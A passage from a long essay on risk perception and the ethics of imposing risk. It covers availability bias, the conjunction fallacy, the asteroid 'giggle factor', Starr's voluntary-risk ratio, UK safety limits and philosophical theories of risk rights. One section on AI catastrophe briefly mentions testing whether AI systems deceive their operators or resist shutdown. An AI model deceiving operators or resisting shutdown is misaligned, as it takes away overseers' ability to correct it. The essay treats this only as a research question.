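The mechanics had about 15 years' experience and still gave the missing causes less than half the weight they should have. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that a second study had the same result. In that study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail.

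The last column comes from what other people said when they saw the full tree, not from a count of real breakdowns. But the shortfall is large, and Russo and Kolzow (1994) found it again in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They tested three explanations: the missing causes don't come to mind, the label "all other problems" is ambiguous, or people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. That trust would be quite reasonable.

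A "??" column is a catch-all like "all other problems", so a policy-maker who adds one to her table will probably give it too little weight. It is hard to say how much too little, because the students knew about batteries and could have thought of them, whereas nobody can draw the full tree for geoengineering.

### Dangers outside anyone's experience

People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. On average, people estimated 183 deaths from botulism, a rare kind of food poisoning, when the true figure was 2. They estimated 1,476 deaths from diabetes, when the true figure was 38,950. They also thought murder was about as common as death from stroke, though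 stroke killed 11 times as many people.

Newspapers had similar biases. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted the articles in two American papers and found about three times as many on murder as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates followed the papers' coverage closely, even after allowing for how common each cause was. Slovic and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the papers caused the errors, since editors may print what readers already care about. In 2012, Thorsten Pachur and colleagues found that students' estimates depended more on deaths among people they knew than on the news.

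People in these studies overestimated rare causes of death such as botulism, which they had all heard of. That finding may not apply to dangers that have never happened, because no one has memories of them. In the 1960s Robert Kates studied people living on flood plains and called them "prisoners of their experience", because they expected no flood worse than the worst they remembered.

Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed in 2004 that people treat a rare event differently depending on whether they read about it or learn about it from experience. In one of their problems, people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Some read these numbers. Others could press two unlabelled buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see the outcomes before making one choice that counted. The gamble was chosen by 36 per cent of those who read the numbers and 72 per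 cent of those who pressed the buttons.

Most people in the second group stopped after about seven presses of each button. Someone who does that has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the loss (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), and the gamble then appears to have no downside. Hertwig's original groups were small, but in 2018 he, Dirk Wulff and Max Mergenthaler-Canseco combined data from more than 6,000 people and confirmed the difference. It arose mainly because people had looked at too few outcomes, and their reasoning may have been sound given what they had seen.

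A lifetime is also a small sample. If a disaster had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, a person who lived for 80 years would have about a 45 per cent chance of never seeing it. When a danger comes from a new technology, nobody has any past experience of it to draw on.

### Large numbers

Concern doesn't always grow with the size of a disaster. In a survey published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Later surveys gave mixed results. In many, people offered more to save more, but usually far less than in proportion.

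Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked a similar question about human extinction in 2019. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people agreed on the order from best to worst. But when asked which gap was bigger, only about 23 per cent chose the gap between losing 80 per cent and losing everyone. Among people told that humanity would have a long and extremely good future if it survived, about 77 per cent chose it.

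It isn't obvious that the 77 per cent are right and the others biased. If only deaths count, the first gap is four times as big as the second, so people who choose it are paying attention to the numbers. Extinction is uniquely bad only if it also matters that future generations never live, and philosophers disagree about that. The experiment does show that most people don't think about those generations unless somebody mentions them.

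Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on risks from AI, believes people switch to a different way of thinking when the subject is extinction. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), he describes people he has met who would never hurt a child but who respond to talk of extinction by wondering whether humanity deserves to survive. This is a personal observation, and he did not test it in an experiment.

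In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues that societies neglect rare catastrophes because nobody remembers one, because very large numbers of victims leave people numb, and because the law can't deter someone from a mistake that would also destroy the courts. The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers, but Wiener thinks it worries less than they do about rare catastrophes.

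Wiener also argues that the best reason for precaution against such dangers is that nobody can learn from experience with them, not that they are uncertain. A city can learn from one bad flood how high to build its walls, but nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that ends civilisation. But he doesn't conclude that every rare catastrophe deserves precautions, since a government could guard against the wrong one or create another danger in the process.

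### Stories that are too convincing

In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people to estimate the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average was 3.1 per cent. Every such earthquake flood would also be a flood in North America, so the second event can't be more likely than the first.

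The *conjunction fallacy* is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts. Many researchers have reproduced it, though how often people commit it depends on how the question is asked. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about a health survey, 65 per cent of participants committed the fallacy when they answered in percentages, but only 25 per cent did when they estimated how many people out of 100 fitted each description.

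People in the flood experiment who read only about a flood probably didn't think of earthquakes, just as the students in the fault-tree experiment didn't think of the missing branches. Estimates rose when a cause was named and fell when one was left out. So people can overestimate the chance of a detailed disaster while underestimating the chance of disaster in general.

Yudkowsky makes much the same point about predictions of extinction. A detailed scenario needs every step to go as described. If it has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has only a 33 per cent chance:

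0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

But a catastrophe needs only one of many routes. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 2 per cent chance, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 18 per cent:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

A list of ten possible routes to disaster, plus any that aren't listed, would make a poor film, so writers choose one route and fill it with detail. The detail makes that route seem more likely than it is, and the audience may forget the others. Showing that the film's plot is impossible rules out only that route.

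There is some evidence that films affect how people see risks. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after the climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* came out in 2004, and people who had seen it were more worried about global warming than people who hadn't. Some viewers may have gone because they were already worried.

Scientists can make a hypothetical danger seem real by warning about it. In the 1970s, biologists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, told the public that their experiments might create dangerous microbes. People praised them at first. But according to an account quoted by Slovic and colleagues, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical and eventually blamed the scientists who had raised them.

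In *Risk Within Reason* (1990), the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argue that society often gives too much weight to unlikely but striking risks and to the unknown risks of new technologies, while neglecting car crashes and poor diets. They add that overreacting to tiny risks slows down technology that might make people healthier and richer. One of their examples is a scare over Chilean grapes, which began when inspectors found traces of cyanide in two grapes in Philadelphia. Nobody could estimate the danger to other consumers.

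Zeckhauser and Viscusi seem to contradict Wiener, but they are mostly discussing dangers that people have seen on the news. They also give an example of a neglected danger, global warming, which was a prime concern of the US Environmental Protection Agency but ranked only 23rd among the American public's environmental worries. In 1990 few people could point to anything that global warming had done to them.

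### The asteroid and the giggle factor

Asteroids more than a kilometre wide hit the Earth about once every 100,000 years, according to Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998). That gives a chance of about 1 in 1,000 per century. Such an impact could devastate a region, and a slightly larger asteroid might threaten civilisation. Chapman, an astronomer who took part in many of the events he describes, notes that the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote about the danger as early as 1941, but for decades hardly anyone except novelists took up the subject.

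Astronomers called the usual reaction to talk of asteroid impacts the "giggle factor". Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, remembered people laughing and asking when the last one had hit (The Dish, *From Amnesia To Armageddon*, 2013). When the American vice president, Dan Quayle, publicly expressed concern about impacts, columnists made fun of him.

Scientific opinion began to change in 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues argued that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. In 1991 geologists identified the crater in Mexico. Congress had asked NASA for studies of the danger in 1990, and in 1992 a NASA committee proposed six telescopes that would cost $50 million, plus $10 million a year to run. NASA allocated less than $500,000 to the search in 1993.

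In 1993, Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a comet that had broken into pieces. In July 1994 the pieces crashed into Jupiter while astronomers around the world watched. By 1998 NASA had a goal of finding 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years. It reached this goal a few years late, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

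The Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*, from November 2000, reports that American astronomers were still complaining about the giggling and that NASA was spending only $2 million a year on the search. But the change after 1994 was large, and better estimates of the danger don't explain much of it. Chapman says that by 1990 the estimates were solid and not very different from those of earlier decades. The 1994 collision with Jupiter gave people something to remember, though it didn't make a collision with the Earth any more likely.

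Even so, ridicule was only one reason for the delay. A workshop in 1981 assessed the danger and worked out how to look for asteroids, but its report never appeared. Chapman asked the people involved and concluded that the workshop's chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work. In 1992 weapons researchers, led by the physicist Edward Teller, proposed practising on an asteroid with a nuclear bomb. Critics suspected that the researchers wanted a new use for missile defence after the Cold War. The head of NASA's planetary science division thought asteroid searches would take money from research he preferred.

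Astronomers also made the opposite mistake. On 11 March 1998 they announced that an asteroid about a mile wide might pass within 40,000 kilometres of the Earth in 2028, and newspapers around the world reported a possible collision. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?*, researchers found older photographs within a day and revised the estimated distance to 950,000 kilometres.

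Fiction may have helped the astronomers as much as it hurt them. Two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out that summer, and Chapman thought they were making people take the subject more seriously. NASA's search took its name, Spaceguard, from an Arthur C. Clarke novel. Space.com's *Shoemaker-Levy 9* reports that Congress supported a bigger search after the films, but Congress had first asked for one eight years earlier.

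### What it proves if a warning sounds absurd

People who warn about new dangers like the asteroid story because the astronomers were right. Their critics can point to many warnings that sounded just as absurd and were wrong. To see what follows, suppose that 1 per cent of all warnings about new dangers are true. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the true ones sound absurd, and 90 per cent of the false ones do. Nobody has measured these figures, but they make the reasoning easier to follow. Out of 10,000 warnings:

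100 true warnings × 0.6 = 60 that sound absurd  
9,900 false warnings × 0.9 = 8,910 that sound absurd  
60 ÷ (60 + 8,910) ≈ 0.67%

So hearing that a warning sounds absurd should lower its probability from 1 per cent to about 0.67 per cent. This is a small change, because sounding absurd is common among true warnings too. The result depends on how big the difference between the two groups is:

| True warnings that sound absurd | False warnings that sound absurd | Chance that an absurd-sounding warning is true |
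|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1% |
| 60% | 90% | 0.67% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.11% |

The bottom row assumes that true warnings rarely sound absurd, which makes absurdity a strong argument against a warning. That may be right for familiar dangers. If a neighbour says a ghost has damaged your boiler, the absurdity counts for a lot, because people know what damages boilers. For unprecedented dangers, the studies of memory and experience suggest that the higher rows are closer to the truth, because almost any warning about something that has never happened will sound strange, whether or not it is true.

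The figure of 0.67 per cent is still low, mostly because the probability that the warning was true started at 1 per cent. Evidence about the critics' psychology cannot raise it above that. If they turn out to laugh at every new warning, true or false, their laughter carries no information (the top row of the table), and the probability returns to 1 per cent. Raising it further requires evidence about the danger itself.

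The motives of the person giving a warning also don't settle whether the danger is real. If Teller would have warned about asteroids whether or not they were dangerous, his warning was no evidence of danger, but it wasn't evidence of safety either. The craters were evidence of danger whatever his motives. Yudkowsky ends his list of biases with a similar caution. Almost anyone who knows the list can accuse an opponent of some bias, so he recommends addressing the opponent's factual mistakes first.

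The physicists who defended particle colliders responded to the public's fears by looking for evidence about black holes, though they could have blamed the fears on films.

A danger's resemblance to a film is also poor evidence that it won't happen. *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident at a nuclear power station, opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979. Twelve days later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The film hadn't made the accident any more or less likely.

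### Is AI catastrophe only speculation?

Critics now make the "science fiction" charge most often against the claim that AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a careful version of this charge in *AI going rogue?*. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. Some authors defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or feelings, and one expected machines to develop motives once they became aware of their own mortality. Few considered who would own such systems or what infrastructure they would need.

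This is a fair criticism of those papers. An argument that requires machines to become conscious has an extra step, and as with the earthquake, that step can make the story more convincing while making it less likely. But an argument that machines are dangerous doesn't need that step, because a system without feelings could still do great harm if it pursued the wrong goal effectively.

Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 and left out books and blogs, which they acknowledge dominate the debate. This was a reasonable way to find carefully reviewed work, but it may have missed the best arguments. Even if they had read everything, a weak case for a danger wouldn't show that the danger was small, any more than the child's faulty proof showed that 97 wasn't prime.

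They also say that nobody can prove or disprove these scenarios, only judge how plausible they are. That is true of the catastrophe as a whole, as it is of an asteroid impact that hasn't happened yet. But astronomers can count craters to estimate how often asteroids hit, and researchers can test separate steps in the argument about AI, such as whether a system will deceive its operators or resist being switched off. A positive result would make the catastrophe more plausible, but it wouldn't by itself show whether people could stop such a system in time.

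Torben Swoboda and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They say that scepticism about AI catastrophe gets plenty of media coverage but little rigorous academic treatment, so they reconstruct and assess three sceptical arguments. One is that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Bareis and colleagues share this worry and list the growing power of large technology companies and the policing of vulnerable groups among the present problems.

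Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed people news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, as we would expect from the research on availability. But they didn't make people less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and every group worried more about those harms than about catastrophe.

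The experiments count against the claim that warnings about catastrophe crowd other concerns out of people's minds, though a few headlines are much less vivid than a film. They don't settle whether such warnings divert government time and money from present harms, since a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can pass two laws.

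## How people and regulators weigh chosen and unchosen risks

People often say they mind a risk more when somebody else imposes it on them. Researchers have tried to measure how much more, first from accident statistics and later with questionnaires. The most famous estimate comes from the engineer Chauncey Starr, who claimed in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

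### Starr's ratio

Starr assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between danger and benefit by trial and error, so past accident records show what risks people are willing to accept. Economists call this the method of *revealed preferences*. He measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure, which let him compare an hour of skiing with an hour in an aeroplane. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities by what people spent on them, and the benefit of involuntary ones by an estimate of how much they added to people's incomes.

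He then plotted risk against benefit, with one curve for voluntary activities and one for involuntary ones. On both curves, risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. His ratio came from the gap between the curves, since the voluntary one was about 1,000 times higher.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's data. The involuntary curve rested on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had not assigned any benefit to natural hazards, so that point could have gone anywhere along the benefit axis. Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted the lines by computer. In their fit, voluntary risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit and involuntary risk with about the sixth power.

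Two lines with such different slopes have no fixed ratio between them. To see how fast it changes, suppose that voluntary risks are 1,000 times greater at some level of benefit. If the benefit is then multiplied by *B*, the ratio becomes:

1,000 × *B*^1.8 ÷ *B*^6 = 1,000 ÷ *B*^4.2

| Benefit, compared with the starting level | Accepted voluntary risk ÷ accepted involuntary risk |
|---|---|
| The same | 1,000 |
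| 2 times | 54 |
| 4 times | 3 |
| 8 times | 0.16 |

In the last row, people accept a greater risk when it is involuntary, but that figure is also unreliable because it comes from a line through three points. Otway and Cohen warned that moving a single point could change the result completely. For example, Starr had estimated the benefit of electric power at about $1,000 per person per year, and they showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. They thought control over a risk and the chance to avoid it probably affect what people accept, but they considered any ratio based on these data speculative.

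Starr's other evidence for the third power was that miners' wages rose with the danger of their work. But when Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for what a miner would earn even in a perfectly safe mine, the remaining pay rose in a straight line with the danger. Smaller mines also tended to have more accidents and pay less, so danger was not the only thing that affected wages.

A better curve would still leave a more basic problem with the involuntary half of the comparison. People's exposure to an involuntary risk reveals what the political system allowed, which may be quite different from what they found acceptable. A skier who buys a lift pass shows that she thinks skiing is worth the danger, but a family living beside a power station may have shown only that it couldn't stop anyone from building one. Starr recognized part of this problem, noting that authorities or dogma could influence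 the public's acceptance of involuntary risks. He also attached caveats to his results, but according to Otway and Cohen, many of those who cited him left them out.

### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people what risks they would accept from 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, smoking, surgery and nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands.

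Some participants rated the risk of each item and others its benefit, giving the lowest item a score of 10. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable as it stood and, if not, how many times safer or riskier it should be. The acceptable level was the perceived risk divided by this factor. If people scored an activity's risk at 50 and wanted the activity to be five times safer, its acceptable risk was 10.

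Finally, participants rated each item on nine seven-point scales. They rated how voluntary the risk was, how well scientists understood it, how well the people exposed understood it, how new it was, how much control people had over it, and how soon the harm would appear. They also rated whether the risk killed many people at once, whether people dreaded it, and how likely an accident was to be fatal.

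Participants thought half of the risks were too high. The risk levels they called acceptable rose with the benefit, as Starr would have predicted, but the correlations were modest (0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits). They did not see involuntary risks as greater (the correlation between the two was only 0.08).

The nine scales overlapped so much that two underlying factors explained most of the variation. A new technology, for instance, also tended to be poorly understood and hard to control. Researchers later named the factors *unknown risk* and *dread risk*. Voluntariness belonged almost entirely to the first, with a loading of 0.89, against 0.03 on the second. (A loading is roughly the correlation between a scale and a factor.)

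The two factors, together with benefit, predicted acceptable risk fairly well. But this result doesn't show how much voluntariness mattered once dread and benefit were taken into account, because the first factor mixed voluntariness with novelty, ignorance and lack of control. People who objected to nuclear power, for example, might have done so because they had no choice about it or because they didn't understand it.

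Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans whom they had recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the 30 items had hardly changed in 35 years, with correlations between the old and new rankings of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. The same two factors appeared, but voluntariness had moved:

| | Loading on unknown risk | Loading on dread risk |
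|---|---|---|
| **Voluntariness, 1978** | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| **Voluntariness, 2013** | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Fox-Glassman and Weber caution that both samples were too small for a precise comparison. The first sample was also unusual, so people in general may not have changed their minds. Other studies by Slovic and his colleagues in the 1980s had already linked involuntary risks with dread.

In 2013, people rated involuntary activities as riskier when the other eight characteristics were held constant. Each step towards "involuntary" on the seven-point scale added about 10 points to the perceived risk, on a scale where handguns scored highest at 77. But involuntary activities were usually also ones that people couldn't control (the correlation was 0.80). With only 30 activities and nine overlapping scales, the effects of individual characteristics are very hard to separate.

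The results on acceptability did not hold up. Acceptable risk was no longer related to benefit, and people were no more likely to want the greatest risks reduced than smaller ones. They rated handguns as the most dangerous item on the list but were content with the current level of risk. On average they wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer but thought the risk from pesticides was about right. Starr's ratio implies the opposite, and the result is so odd that the question may have confused people. Fischhoff's participants had also been told that the task was "difficult, if not impossible".

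The voluntariness ratings also cast doubt on Starr's work. On a scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary), people gave motor vehicles 3.04 and commercial aviation 2.88, both closer to voluntary than involuntary. Starr had counted both as involuntary. If he had followed these later ratings, electric power would have been the only man-made risk left on his involuntary curve.

### What "involuntary" means

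The disagreement about cars and aeroplanes supports a 1997 argument by Cass Sunstein, the critic of strong precautionary principles, that risks do not divide neatly into voluntary and involuntary ones. When people call a risk involuntary, they often mean that those exposed don't know enough about it or that avoiding it would be a heavy burden, and both are matters of degree.

If an employer hides the danger of a toxic dust from a worker who breathes it in, the risk seems plainly involuntary, even if a cheap mask would protect him. If the employer explains the danger and supplies the mask, a worker who leaves it in his locker seems to have chosen the risk. The difference is what the worker knows, since protection was cheap in both cases.

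Someone living in a smoggy city may know all about the smog, but to escape it she might have to give up her job and live far from her friends. Her neighbour, who has retired and was already planning to move to the coast, can escape it easily. It would be strange for a regulator to label the smog itself voluntary or involuntary when one of them can avoid it so much more easily than the other.

Flying is harder to classify. A passenger chooses to buy a ticket, knows that planes occasionally crash and can usually stay at home. But once the plane takes off, she can do nothing to prevent an accident. People who call the risk involuntary may be thinking of this lack of control. Driving feels different because the driver steers the car herself, though she can't control the other vehicles on the road.

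People can also rate a risk as more voluntary than it is, as smoking shows. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated smoking 1.66, almost as voluntary as skiing at 1.57. Smokers today generally know that cigarettes kill, but many became addicted as teenagers and find it extremely hard to stop. If the difficulty of avoiding a risk affects how voluntary it is, smoking is much less voluntary than skiing.

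Sunstein's analysis is useful because it points to remedies. When people lack information about a risk, a government can require a warning. A warning does little for the woman in the smoggy city, who needs cleaner air or help moving. A regulator who knows only that both risks are "involuntary" can't tell which remedy to use.

But the analysis doesn't account for every complaint about imposed risk. Two families might each face a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying from lung cancer, one from radon, a natural radioactive gas given off by the rock under its home, and the other from a gas released by a nearby factory. Both families know the danger, and moving would cost them the same. By Sunstein's two tests their risks are equally involuntary, yet only the second family has somebody to complain about. Starr's data have the same gap, because he put natural hazards on the same curve as electric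 power.

Part of the second family's complaint may be about distribution. The factory's owners make money from a process that endangers the family and gives it nothing in return. The owners could at least partly answer this complaint by paying compensation or cutting the risk.

Suppose the owners have fitted a filter at their other factory, in a wealthy suburb, but not at this one, because they think the people here matter less. The family could then also complain of being treated with contempt. Money might not settle that complaint, and offering it could make things worse if the owners thought paying excused them from caring.

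Sunstein could reply that these complaints are about fairness and respect and have little to do with voluntariness. That seems right, and it is a good reason to name them separately. It doesn't settle whether the family would still have a complaint if the owners paid generously and fitted the filter but never asked them. Answering that requires a moral theory of imposing risk.

People seem to care whether they are asked before a risk is imposed on them. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997) report in *Science, Values, and Risk* that developers in California proposed 34 solid-waste incinerators in the 1980s and had to cancel or postpone 28 of them. Some American states tried to overcome local opposition by taking the decision away from local governments, but this often backfired. Kunreuther and Slovic favour guidelines that let residents investigate a proposed site, negotiate terms and refuse. They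 report that these guidelines have helped in a number of cases. But the guidelines also include inspections and fines for breaking safety rules, which may have reassured residents as much as the right to refuse did.

### Limits for workers and for the public

Regulators have to act without an agreed definition of "voluntary", so many of them use a simpler distinction between people who face a danger at work and members of the public who happen to be nearby.

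Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out its approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Its figures are for one person's chance of being killed in a year:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| **Unacceptable above** | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Broadly acceptable below** | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The upper limit for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". The limit for workers has exceptions for a few unusually dangerous jobs. Between the upper and lower limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. A company below the upper limit must therefore still make the public safer if it can do so at a reasonable cost.

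These limits are high. A worker who spent 40 years at the upper limit would have about a 4 per cent chance of dying from the job (1 − 0.999⁴⁰), and a resident who spent 80 years at the public limit would have a 0.8 per cent chance of dying from the hazard.

HSE allows workers 10 times the risk it allows the public, far less than Starr's factor of 1,000. The two figures use different units, however, since HSE counts risk per year and Starr counted it per hour of exposure. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year is exposed for about a fifth as long as a neighbour who never leaves home:

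Worker: (1 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,800 hours ≈ 56 in 100 million per hour  
Neighbour: (1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1.1 in 100 million per hour

The ratio is then about 50, still far below 1,000. The choice of unit can also change whether a danger seems to be growing. Kunreuther and Slovic give the example of American coal mines between 1950 and 1970, where accidental deaths fell per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner.

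Radiation limits follow the same pattern. In a written answer recorded in Hansard (2002), a British minister gave the legal limits on a person's annual dose, in millisieverts:

| | Workers | Members of the public | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From 1986** | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| **From 2000** | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Both groups got more protection in 2000, but the public's limit fell further, so the ratio doubled.

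Workers and the public differ in more than whether they chose the risk, so these ratios don't show how much weight regulators give to voluntariness alone. Workers are paid, usually get training and protective equipment, and are nearly all adults, while the public includes babies and people who are already ill. A resident may also live near several hazards at once, which is a reason to keep the risk from each one low. And some workers have little choice. A man in a town with one employer may find it harder to leave his job than a wealthy neighbour would find it to move house.

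On a page updated in June 2025, HSE said that it was moving the 2001 framework to its website with "no intent to change the principles". Regulators may apply it differently to nuclear power, though. In a March 2026 statement, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the government promised an independent panel to review how regulators and the nuclear industry interpret the framework. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) said the same month that it expected new, more proportionate methods to be fully in place by mid-2027, according to *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity*.

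A numerical limit is little use when nobody can estimate the risk. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* suggests that the three classes (unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable) could cover such risks too. It adds that society may want to control risks that it considers unfair or that people don't understand, and gives genetically modified organisms as an example. But a regulator who can't compare a risk with a limit such as 1 in 10,000 has to classify it by judgement, though she can still ask whether a company has taken every reasonable precaution.

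### Whether people are right to object

If a government gives extra weight to imposed risks, some people may die as a result. Suppose it has £10 million to spend on safety. Cleaning up factory emissions would save one life for every £2 million, and safer equipment for climbers would save one for every £500,000. The government could save 5 of the factory's neighbours or 20 climbers.

At best, Starr's statistics show which risks people tolerate, and the questionnaires show which risks people say they would tolerate. Neither can settle whether the government should save the neighbours. Most people might choose the neighbours and still be wrong, because they may have forgotten how many climbers would die or may find a poisonous gas more frightening than a fall.

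People's objections can still be evidence of a moral reason behind them. Kunreuther and Slovic argue that the public's view of risk includes legitimate values that experts miss when they count only expected deaths. They ask, for example, whether a risk imposed on a child is more serious than one an adult knowingly accepts. Most people would say yes, and their answer doesn't seem to depend on a mistake about probability.

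The evidence would be stronger if people still objected after researchers had ruled out other explanations. Researchers could describe the families with the radon and the factory, specify the same disease and the same odds for both, and ask which risk the government should reduce first. If people still chose the factory, neither dread of the disease nor confusion about the odds could explain it. The psychometric studies couldn't test this because they compared whole activities, such as skiing and nuclear power, which differ in many ways.

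Even a firm and well-informed objection can be a prejudice. Residents may object as strongly to a hostel for refugees as to a chemical plant, so we can't distinguish the two objections by surveying only how strongly people feel. We have to ask the residents for their reasons and judge whether those reasons are good. The family beside the factory can object that the owners put them in danger and kept the profit, and that reason doesn't depend on how frightened they are.

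## When it is permissible to put others at risk

A right against every risk would forbid almost everything people do, which philosophers call the *problem of paralysis*. Suppose the family beside the factory claims a right not to be exposed to any danger. The factory would have to close, and nobody could drive past their house, since a burst tyre might send the car through their fence. The people next door couldn't light a stove, in case the fire spread. The family would have to give up driving and cooking too, because their neighbours would have the same right.

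The owners might prefer a rule that permits any activity whose total benefits outweigh its total harms. This rule would let people drive and cook. But it could also let the factory run even if it killed several neighbours, as long as enough customers each saved a few pence.

A moral theory can't avoid this choice by covering only harms that are certain to happen, because hardly any are. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who points out that even someone who aims a gun at another person's head and pulls the trigger isn't certain to hurt them, because the gun might misfire.

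### Adding up the risks

Adding up expected harms works best for decisions that affect many people in the same way. Hansson imagines a region that can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, random variation largely averages out, so about 100 more people will actually die each year if seat belts are optional.

Chance doesn't even out in a single decision about a rare event. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50 people with a 1 in 10 chance of one that kills one person:

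0.001 × 50 = 0.05 expected deaths  
0.1 × 1 = 0.1 expected deaths

One option can have fewer expected deaths than another, but nobody can know in advance which will kill fewer people. Hansson accepts that a government could choose the option with fewer expected deaths as a general policy, because the results would even out over many decisions. That reasoning doesn't cover the risk of a nuclear war, because no number of other decisions could make up for one.

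Hansson also objects that minimising expected deaths can concentrate risk on one person. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can stop it. If the manager sends him in, he has a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion. If she releases the gas outside, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending him in gives 0.9 expected deaths rather than 10, but Hansson thinks she could rationally refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman.

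This example would be more convincing if the numbers were closer, since about ten people would die to spare one man. Suppose the gas gave each neighbour only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman would then mean 0.9 expected deaths, against 1 if he stayed away. Someone who adds up expected harms would still send him to a very likely death, but a manager who refused would not seem irrational.

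### Rights with a limit or a price

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm can be and still violate somebody's rights. He doubted that the question could be answered by setting a limit, such as 1 in 10,000, below which a risk violates nobody's rights. Stealing even a penny from someone violates her rights, so defenders of rights don't recognise a minimum harm, and it is unclear why they should recognise a minimum probability.

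Hansson concedes that a tiny chance of a large harm isn't the same as a tiny harm that is certain, but he argues that we can't work out where to put the limit from the idea of a right. As with a series of pesticide approvals, ten factories could each stay below the limit while together exposing the family to a risk well above it.

Other philosophers think people may endanger others if they compensate them. Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished *infringing* a right, which can be justified, from *violating* it, which can't. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, gives the example of using someone's property without permission to save a life. David McCarthy suggested that people should be liable for the risks they impose. Other writers had objected that similar ideas are incompatible with negligence law, in which a claimant normally has to show that somebody has harmed her. Handfield and Pisciotta,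 in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, argue that these objections don't succeed against McCarthy's theory.

Requiring compensation for every risk would be impractical. If a driver gives each person on her route a 1 in a billion chance of death, and we value a life at £2 million, she owes each of them 0.2 pence. Finding them would cost her far more than paying them. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that limits and compensation both face serious practical problems, and that paralysis seems to defeat a right against risk unless somebody can explain where the limit lies.

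Payment also doesn't seem to replace consent. On this view, the family would have no complaint if the factory's owners paid them generously and fitted a filter, even if nobody had asked them, so a company with enough money could endanger anyone it liked.

### A fair share of risks and benefits

Hansson starts from the right that causes the paralysis but makes it *prima facie*, meaning it holds unless something overrides it. He then asks what could override it.

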